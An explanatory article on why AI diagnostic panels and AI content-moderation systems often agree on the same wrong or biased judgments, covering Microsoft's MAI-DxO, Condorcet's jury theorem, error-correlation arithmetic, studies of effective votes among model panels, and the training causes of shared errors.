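# How AI diagnostic panels and AI content moderators agree on wrong or biased judgments

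## What AI diagnostic panels and AI moderation systems do

An AI panel is a group of AI systems that judge the same case before giving a single answer. The members, or agents, may be different language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write) or copies of one model, each with its own role and instructions. Developers of medical software build panels to diagnose patients. Online platforms use related arrangements for content moderation, which is deciding which posts break a site's rules. In both fields, people tend to take agreement among the systems as a sign that the judgment is sound, but the systems sometimes agree on an unsound one.

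Two invented cases show the problem. In the first, a man of 58 has a cough and a dense patch in the upper part of one lung. Three agents, set up as a radiologist, a lung specialist and a cancer specialist, read his scan, and all three diagnose lung cancer. A week later, a biopsy shows tuberculosis. All three agents are copies of one model, which tends to read such patches as tumours.

In the second case, a gay woman posts on a social network that she is going to Pride with her friends, and she calls them by a slur that many gay people have reclaimed. One AI moderator labels the post hate speech, a second checks and confirms the label, and the post is removed. No laboratory test can prove the two moderators wrong, as the biopsy does for the diagnostic panel.

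### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a separate vote, in which several different models judge the same case without seeing each other's answers and a program takes the majority answer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of language models in moderation by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 study in which Horych had three models label texts for media bias and kept the majority label. This produced 48,330 labelled examples, roughly ten times as many as existing human-labelled collections. Smaller models trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on human ones. Kath and colleagues think the method carries over directly to abuse detection. However, any mistake that all three models made would enter the training data as a correct label.

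In a role-playing panel, one model plays several members, who discuss the case until they settle on an answer. Each member sees what the others have written. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO works this way. It is a research prototype that has so far run only on simulated cases.

In a chain, one system checks or refines another's decision. Platforms already use chains, mostly because of the volume of posts. According to Kath and colleagues, running a large reasoning model on every post is often too slow and too expensive, so small, fast models screen everything and larger ones typically handle the grey areas, such as sarcasm or harassment that depends on context. Later in the process, language models also summarise evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations for users who appeal. Meta, for example, has automated steps in both removal and appeal. Unlike systems that vote, the second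 system in a chain receives only the posts that the first one passes on, so it can reverse a false positive (permitted content that the first system called a violation) but can't review a post that the first system confidently let through.

Platforms rarely publish which models they use at each step, whether the checking model is built on the same base model as the one it checks, or how often the two agree. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether the second model's judgment is meaningfully independent of the first's.

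### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAI-DxO and a test for it, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into step-by-step encounters. Each encounter opens with two or three sentences about the patient, and the panel has to ask for any other information. One opening describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, shadows on his medical images and a high share of red cells in his blood.

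A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific question or test order and refuses vague requests. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because in early trials the reply "not available" had signaled to doctors and models that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly improper, and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

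One language model plays all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate. The role's task is to spot when the panel has fixed on its first idea, to point out findings that do not fit, and to propose tests that could prove the leading diagnosis false.
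- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would tell as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would tell little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel agrees to ask the patient questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. It may commit only when its certainty passes a threshold, and it gets one attempt. If it asks questions or orders tests, it receives the new findings and debates again. In some versions, a budget tracker adds up the costs, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing the price.

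Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When the same model played the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. The researchers picked this case by hand, so it illustrates how the panel can help but is weak evidence of how often it does. They saw the same pattern in a number of cases where the panel and the single model disagreed: the panel looked for evidence against its own idea, while o3 alone seemed to stay with its first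 impression.

Dr. Challenger runs on the same model as the roles it challenges, which limits what it can catch. It can draw attention to a finding that the others passed over, but if the model never learned that a certain disease can look like the case at hand, none of the five roles can supply that knowledge.

### How much the panel adds to the model

Microsoft's researchers published a larger evaluation in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the underlying model. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes them as saying that the panel correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 hard journal cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 more typical cases, all emergency department patients admitted to hospital, the panel scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could use textbooks and online references; without them,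 they solved 22% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

GPT-5 itself accounts for most of the panel's 47-percentage-point lead over the physicians. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian news article on the study (Antipov, 2026), reports that the model alone solved 78.9% of the 304 hard cases, or about 240. The panel solved about 253, which added about four percentage points to the lead.

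The 2025 experiments, which used o3, had similar results. They also included an "ensemble", in which several panels work through the case separately and another panel picks the best of their diagnoses.

| Arrangement, all running on o3 | Hard cases solved | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
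| Ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues found that the increase from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, but the ensemble's gain was. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the system with the widely repeated figure of 85%, which describes an ensemble of several panels rather than a single panel. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average gain across models from different developers was 11 points.

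Even the small gain for strong models may not come from having several members. In the 2025 comparison, the single model had a prompt of only a few lines, whereas the panel had detailed instructions to track hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and weigh the value of each test. A single model with those instructions might have made up part of the difference. Single models do well elsewhere too. In April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study that tested one OpenAI reasoning model, partly on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed physicians.

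The panel more clearly saves money. With o3, it cut the cost of tests by 40% while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. But whether it costs less than physicians depends on the settings. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports the researchers' finding that work-ups cost less when the system designs them. Antipov reports that the GPT-5 panel without a budget spent $5,431 per case, more than the physicians' $4,725, and that only the budgeted versions cost less than the physicians, at $2,241 with 80.9% accuracy and $1,303 with 79.6%.

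The benchmark's hard cases also leave out healthy people and patients with harmless complaints, to whom a panel's false agreement could do a lot of harm. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure false positives, meaning healthy people whom the system calls ill. The test would not penalise a panel whose members all lean towards finding a disease. The cases are also text only, so the system did not examine patients or read scans. The physicians in the comparison worked alone, without the specialists to whom they would normally refer such patients. Antipov adds that all 15 people who wrote the *Science* paper work for Microsoft and hold its shares.

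Researchers plan to first test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, to see how well it can sort people in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Patients will get their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and the researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent conclusions. Microsoft's announcement gave no start date, according to EconoTimes.

### Why developers build panels anyway

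One reason for a second check is that it often catches occasional mistakes. A language model can misread a value or skip a line in a long record, and it can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Another reason to use a panel is to cover many specialties. Nori and colleagues compare this to hospitals, where generalists and specialists combine what they know because medicine is too large for any one doctor. But they also argue that the strongest language models already combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, which weakens the analogy. If so, labelling one copy "cardiologist" and another "oncologist" gives neither any knowledge that the other lacks. The labels can still steer what each copy attends to, which may help.

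Posts arrive faster than human moderators can read them, and new slang and coded insults appear faster than people can label examples. A second automated check costs far less than a human reviewer and lets a platform say that more than one system assessed a post.

### Random error, shared error and bias

How much a panel helps depends on the type of mistake. A random error is one that another run or another model would probably not repeat. Voting removes most random errors, provided the panel's members make them on different cases.

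A shared error occurs when two or more systems make the same mistake on the same case, as happened with the tuberculosis patient. Running his panel again, or adding a fourth copy, would most likely return the same wrong answer and make it look better supported.

Bias is a lean in one direction, and it does the most harm when it falls on one group of people. Shared error and bias overlap but are not the same. Models that mistake tuberculosis for cancer equally often in every group of patients share an error but treat the groups alike. If they make the mistake mainly in patients from one country, they are also biased. A single model can be biased, but members of a panel agree on biased judgments when they lean the same way.

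Moderation models can consistently label too many or too few messages as abusive. A 2025 study by Zhang, summarised by Kath and colleagues, found both errors in models that are now several generations old. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few messages as abusive, probably because most of their training examples were harmless. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which their developers had tuned with human feedback to be cautious, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompt wordings. If a panel used two of the cautious models, they would tend to confirm each other's false positives. A cautious model and a lenient one would disagree more often, and the platform could then send the disputed posts to a person.

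### What counts as the right answer

Calling an agreed judgment wrong requires a reference answer, which is the diagnosis or label used to score a system.

In diagnosis, the reference answer usually rests on a fact about the body, which later evidence such as a biopsy, a culture or the course of the illness can settle. For the hard cases in Microsoft's benchmark, the reference answer is the diagnosis the journal published. Matching an answer to it takes judgment, because two doctors can describe one disease in different words. In the 2025 experiments, another model, the Judge, graded each answer from one to five. A four or better counted as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same. The Judge ran on o3, the same model that played the panel. This could let the model mark its own mistakes as correct, so physicians regraded 112 diagnoses. They disagreed with the Judge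 on five, and found it too strict in four of those. Reference answers from ordinary practice are less reliable, since a hospital record can contain a wrong diagnosis that nobody corrected.

Moderation systems are judged against labels that people assigned while applying a policy. People differ in the labels they assign, and no independent test, like a biopsy in medicine, can show who is right. Kath and colleagues collect some of the evidence for this disagreement. In Hartvigsen's 2022 dataset, which consists largely of statements with an implied insult, human annotators agreed only moderately on what was harmful. Yao found in 2024 that annotators with a strong tendency to belittle themselves marked significantly more messages as harmful than annotators with a more rational outlook, who often rated the same messages neutral. Judgments also depend on context. "Sorry, I cannot do it for you"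 can be polite or abusive depending on the tone of voice, which a written transcript does not capture.

A moderation panel can be wrong because it misapplies the platform's policy or because the policy itself is flawed. In the constructed case, if the policy allows people to use a reclaimed slur about themselves, the two AI moderators misapplied it, and a careful reader of the rules can show this. If the policy bans the word outright, they applied it correctly, and the woman's objection is to the rule. Scoring the moderators against reference labels does not distinguish between these errors. If most of the annotators had never seen the word used in a friendly way, the label would be "hate speech", and the two moderators would be scored as correct.

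## How much agreement proves when errors are correlated

If every case has one right answer and somebody eventually learns it, how much a second or a ninth opinion adds is a question of probability. The usual starting point is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly than a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

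If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, because any of the three can be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. With five such judges, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and with nine, 98.0%.

Judges' errors are independent when one judge's mistake on a case does not make another judge's mistake on it more likely. Keeping the judges apart does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. AI models that vote separately still read the same scan or post, and they have learned from much of the same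 text.

Sorting cases by what misleads the judges would probably not rescue the theorem. Among scans on which tuberculosis looks like a tumour, for instance, the judges' remaining mistakes might well be independent, but each judge is probably wrong more often than right. The theorem then works in reverse, so a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

In a second set of nine judges, each is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of cases but only 20% of the time on the other fifth, which are misleading. Each judge's accuracy again averages 80%. The majority gets practically every ordinary case right but only 2% of the misleading ones, so it is right in 80.4% of all cases. The eight extra judges add less than half a percentage point, whereas independent judges would add 18 points.

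### How often two systems are wrong together

How often two systems err on the same cases depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on their error correlation, ρ, which measures how much more often they err together than chance would produce. A ρ of 0 means no relation, and 1 means complete overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the formula for the rate of shared errors.

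Let E₁ equal 1 when the first system errs and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Over many cases, the average of E₁ is p₁ and the average of E₂ is p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both systems err, so its average is the joint error rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives:

covariance = P(both wrong) − p₁·p₂

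The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap in errors expected by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap from correlation, and its square roots convert ρ into a share of cases. If ρ = 0, the second term is zero and only the coincidental overlap remains. If the systems tend to err on different cases, ρ is negative and the overlap is smaller than expected by coincidence.

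Accuracy scores alone give little information about how often two systems are wrong on the same cases. Gorbett and colleagues note that independent systems with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the worse system also erred on every case that the better one got wrong, the joint rate would be 5%, ten times higher. This is the maximum, because every shared error is also an error of the better system. With these error rates, the correlation ρ therefore cannot exceed about 0.69.

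### Two moderators and 100,000 posts

A platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. Two AI moderators each catch 95% of the violations and wrongly flag 2% of the permitted posts. The platform removes a post when both flag it.

One moderator alone would flag 950 violations and 1,980 permitted posts. Only 32% of its flags would be right, because permitted posts are much more common than violations.

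If the two moderators err independently, both flag a given violation with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so they agree in flagging about 903 violations. Both flag a given permitted post with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so they agree in flagging about 40 permitted posts. About 96% of the posts that both flag are therefore real violations.

Now suppose the two moderators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both on violations and on permitted posts. Because the moderators have equal error rates, the formula simplifies to p² + ρ·p(1−p).

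1. Both miss a violation with probability 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0025 + 0.02375 = 0.02625.
2. Each misses 5% of violations, but adding those shares counts the joint misses twice. Both therefore catch a violation with probability 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.02625 = 0.92625, or about 926 of the 1,000.
3. Both wrongly flag a permitted post with probability 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0004 + 0.0098 = 0.0102, or about 1,010 of the 99,000.
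4. The share of joint flags that are right is 926 ÷ (926 + 1,010), or about 48%.

More than half of the removals are now mistakes, although neither moderator has become less accurate.

| Error correlation | Violations both flag | Permitted posts both flag | Joint flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 903 | 40 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 907 | 234 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 914 | 525 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 926 | 1,010 | 48% |
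| 1 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, one joint flag in five is wrong. When errors are rare, very few joint errors happen by coincidence, so a small correlation can multiply them. The share of joint flags that are right also depends on how common violations are. In a queue of user-reported posts, perhaps one in ten would break the rules, and about 91% of joint flags would then be right at a correlation of 0.5.

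The example assumes that the correct label of every post is known, which is rare in real moderation. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four language models on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test posts with reference labels. Each model scored above 95% when averaged over hateful and harmless posts. But all four were wrong on the same post 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, even after adjusting for some kinds of post being harder than others. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of an individual, where the models applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's, so some of the error correlation in moderation comes from disagreement about definitions.

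### Two readers and a missed disease

In diagnosis, a missed disease can do as much harm as a false alarm. If two systems each miss 10% of 1,000 patients with tuberculosis, and their errors are independent, about 10 patients will be missed by both.

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) provides a more realistic correlation. It tested six image-reading models on 856 chest X-rays and found an average error correlation of 0.46. At that value, two systems that each miss 10% of patients would both miss the same patient with probability 0.1² + 0.46 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0514, or about 51 times in 1,000. The second system would then catch about half of the first one's misses, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their errors were independent. The number of joint misses also depends on which models are paired. Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.11 with one model and 0.82 with another, which would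 mean about 20 joint misses with the first and 84 with the second.

These correlations are only a rough guide to tuberculosis, because Wang and Li counted any invented or overlooked finding as an error. They also asked different kinds of questions, and most models made far fewer errors on yes-or-no questions than on requests for a diagnosis. Models that write free text nearly always made at least one error when asked for a diagnosis. Part of the correlation therefore probably comes from some questions being harder for every model, rather than from models sharing the same flaw.

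### The effective number of votes

For larger panels, a formula from survey statistics sums up the overlap in one figure. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ between pairs, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For answers that are either right or wrong, φ is the same measure as ρ. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent scores divides their variance by k. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the average varies as much as an average of fewer independent scores.

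Nine judges count as nine votes when the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0, and as one vote when it is 1. For any φ between those values, the number of effective votes stays below 1/φ however many judges join, so at φ = 0.5 no panel reaches two. This number measures redundancy rather than accuracy, and a panel with two effective votes can still be right 93% of the time if its members are accurate.

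In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label was the reference answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, only slightly more than the 1.96 that panels of five averaged.

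The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored lower than its best member, at 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. However, a developer needs cases with known answers to find out which model is best.

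All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them and wrong on 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Every model was wrong on 51 pairs, when independence predicts fewer than one. They all chose the same wrong answer on 29 of those pairs and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22.

### Shared error or shared difficulty

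Some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for everyone, and judges can fail on them together without sharing a flaw. Kohli used the human labels to distinguish shared flaws from hard cases. He rated a pair as harder the more the hundred people disagreed about it, and sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty.

A simulation then gave each model its real pattern of mistakes at each difficulty level but drew its votes independently of the others. The simulated panel scored 94%, whereas it would have done about as badly as the real one if difficulty had caused the overlap. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten finer levels.

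In a second test, Kohli shuffled each model's mistakes among pairs of the same difficulty. This kept each model's error rate at each difficulty level but broke any link between the models' mistakes on particular pairs. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the original value.

However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a machine. A pair that people find easy may be hard for every language model, and Kohli's method would count the resulting failures as shared error. This distinction should do little to reassure anyone who relies on a panel, because the models still get these cases wrong together, even though they look easy to people.

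The reference answers are a bigger problem. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these "errors" are minority readings of ambiguous sentences, as with disputed labels in moderation.

### Weighted votes, human votes and larger panels

Giving better judges more weight helped little. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy on other pairs, and separately by a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one on any of four datasets. A third method, which gave more weight to models whose errors overlapped less, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. For six of the nine models, removing just that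 model made the panel slightly more accurate.

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten annotators would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. This implies average correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The estimate uses pooled labels rather than labels from the same ten people, so it could miss biases that a real team of reviewers shares.

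Kohli's main tests concern language inference, not medicine or moderation. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested both inference and moderation in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* On the same three inference datasets, they found that 32 models supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, supplied 1.68, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.58. The researchers had sampled the comments evenly by the share of people who called them toxic, from almost none to almost all. Contested comments were therefore probably more common than in an ordinary stream of posts, which may have raised the correlation.

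Li and colleagues also compared the panel's split of votes with the split of human opinion on each comment. By this measure, the 32 models together were about as informative as 1.5 randomly chosen people. A platform therefore cannot assume that a lopsided vote among its models means its users would agree.

In medicine, the evidence comes from exam-style questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a majority vote of twelve models on 3,076 questions from four collections. The vote was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best committee chosen in hindsight reached only 89.4%. Correlated errors are not the only reason for the small gain, because weaker models can also outvote a strong one.

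### Cases that every model gets wrong

A vote can only return an answer that some member gave. Chen (2026) therefore argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on the same cases, and those cases make up a share β of the total, neither a vote nor a program that picks one model for each case can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

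Correlations between pairs of systems do not determine β. Suppose three systems each err on 10 of 100 cases, and every pair shares two errors. β is 2% if all three err on the same two cases, but zero if the third system is right whenever the other two err together. The error rates and the pairwise correlation of 0.11 are the same either way.

But a majority vote between two options fails on six cases in the second version instead of two, because whichever two systems err together outvote the third. A low β therefore means only that some system in the panel has the right answer, and the other systems may still outvote it.

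On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, less than half the actual share. A developer who wants to know β has to count joint failures on cases with known answers.

How often all models fail together also depends on the form of the question. On 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that all 52 models tested got wrong. With so many models, one will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Diagnosis is usually open-ended too. Moderation with two possible labels is more like multiple choice, so the more likely failure there is a wrong majority outvoting a few correct members.

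A panel of five language models graded the written science answers, so the 12.7% may contain shared errors. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, show how much the grading can matter. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 10,000 medical exam questions, and a language model grader marked all four wrong on 3.0%. But the grader passed 88.8% of the largest model's answers, while only 83.3% of that model's readable answers matched the key. The grader apparently rewarded confident medical prose, so it probably also missed some questions that all four got wrong. On general-knowledge questions, it often marked down answers that had picked the right option.

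### What voting can and cannot remove

Chen also describes a simple model of a panel in which all members err together on some cases and independently on the rest. Suppose that they all err on 3% of cases and that each errs independently on 10% of the others. A single member is then wrong on 12.7% of all cases. A majority vote of three members reduces the error rate to 5.7% and a vote of nine reduces it to 3.1%, but adding more members cannot bring it below the 3% of cases on which they all err together.

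Copies of one model make fewer independent errors than different models do, so combining their answers corrects fewer mistakes. When Chen ran the same model repeatedly on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the error correlation between runs was 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At 0.80, five runs are worth about 1.2 independent votes. Giving panel members different role instructions might lower the correlation, but Chen's runs did not include any.

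In the invented panel of nine, nearly all the wrong verdicts are unanimous, so checking only the split decisions would find almost none of them. Real panels are less extreme. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous pairs and 63.1% of those with at least one dissenter, so agreement did help identify the safer cases. But 29 unanimous answers were wrong, and a rule that sent only split votes to a person would have missed all of them.

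## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. They may have been trained on the same text, the same human labels or each other's outputs, and their developers may have tuned them in similar ways. Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. Several of these factors apply to most models on the market, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Sometimes several hospitals or platforms get the same wrong answer simply because they are using the same system.

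### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average among 349 models was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

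Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so models with little else in common can pick the same wrong option more often than they would at random. But models also give the same wrong answers when they have to write their own. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 mathematics problems. On 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong, those models reached the same wrong answer.

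The same paper concludes that polling models cannot make them more truthful where nobody can check the answers, but its data are too limited to support that. Its four main question sets contain 35 to 100 questions each. On one factual set, a vote among 25 answers from a single model scored 79.9%, against 74.0% for single answers, but with a margin of error from 72% to 88%, the true gain could be zero or large. The set of 35 comes from an exam whose makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, so low scores on it are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions.

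Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

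Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor performance to shared errors. That is probably only part of the reason, because the 15 models averaged about 75% and the weaker ones could outvote the stronger ones.

Models can fail on the same question without sharing a false belief. Some of the hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and one depended on a court ruling issued after their training. Models also tended to choose concrete answers over options such as "none of the above". One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A diagnostic panel could fail in a similar way if the record all its members read lacked the decisive test result.

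Separately built models still differ, and the differences can be useful. *LLMs as a Jury*, a 2026 paper on reasoning problems, compared ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model had written to each problem. Choosing the answer with the most support from a group of separately trained models beat choosing the answer that the original model gave most often on all seven benchmarks. The gain was 20 percentage points on one benchmark and between 0.5 and 7.2 on the others.

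### Overlapping training text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and developers draw much of that writing from the same places. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, notes that the training data of most leading models include major public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If many of those pages repeat a false statement, a model that predicts them well will tend to repeat it. Likewise, if the pages describe a disease only in its typical form, every model trained on them may miss an unusual case.

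There is good evidence that individual models pick up errors from their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models reproduced such errors, and adds that later tuning removes some common misconceptions.

The evidence that shared text causes shared errors is more circumstantial. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Few people write about obscure scripts, so the models may well have learned from the same handful of pages. But the questions could also be hard for other reasons. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes. This would be very expensive at the size of today's leading models.

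Shared facts cannot be the whole explanation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score accounts for a model's general preference for one letter. The researchers conclude that the agreement comes from built-in tendencies rather than shared knowledge, but models could also have learned the same guessing habits from the same text.

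### Shared human labels

A model learns from people's labels how to distinguish, for example, an insult from a joke. If two companies train moderation models on the same public collection of labelled posts, both models will tend to learn its labelling mistakes and its definition of hate speech. In medicine, two companies might train X-ray systems on the same hospital archive. If the radiologists there often overlooked a certain fracture, both systems would learn to classify those images as normal.

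There is little evidence of how much this mechanism matters. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing the mistakes models made when sorting texts into categories. Large language models with similar training data and procedures made similar errors. RoBERTa, an older, smaller model that researchers train on labelled examples of the task itself, drew the boundaries between categories differently because it relied more on those examples. This suggests that labels can strongly affect a model's errors, so two models like RoBERTa trained on the same labels would probably make many of the same errors.

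In one of the three tasks, errors overlapped most between runs of the same model with different prompts, the same setup that a role-playing panel uses.

### Training on other models' outputs

Developers often train a model on text or labels that another model produced, because this costs less than paying people. The new model can then learn the older one's mistakes along with its skills. If two companies train on output from the same older model, their products may share mistakes even though neither company has seen the other's work.

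An experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a model inherits from another model that labels its training data. The researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels. They then looked at the test questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model got right after training on correct labels. After training on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model answered only 71.9% of these questions correctly. It probably missed the other 28% partly because it had copied the smaller model's mistakes.

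The copying was far from complete, and the larger models ended up more accurate than their teachers on average. Outside the laboratory, the effect is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose whose outputs they trained on. Some pairs of products give suspiciously similar answers. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

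### Similar tuning

After initial training, companies tune their models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters at every company prefer a definite answer to an admission of doubt, all the models may learn to name a disease when they should ask for another test. Tuning can also push moderation models towards the same mistake, as with the two cautious models described earlier, which both labelled too many messages as abusive.

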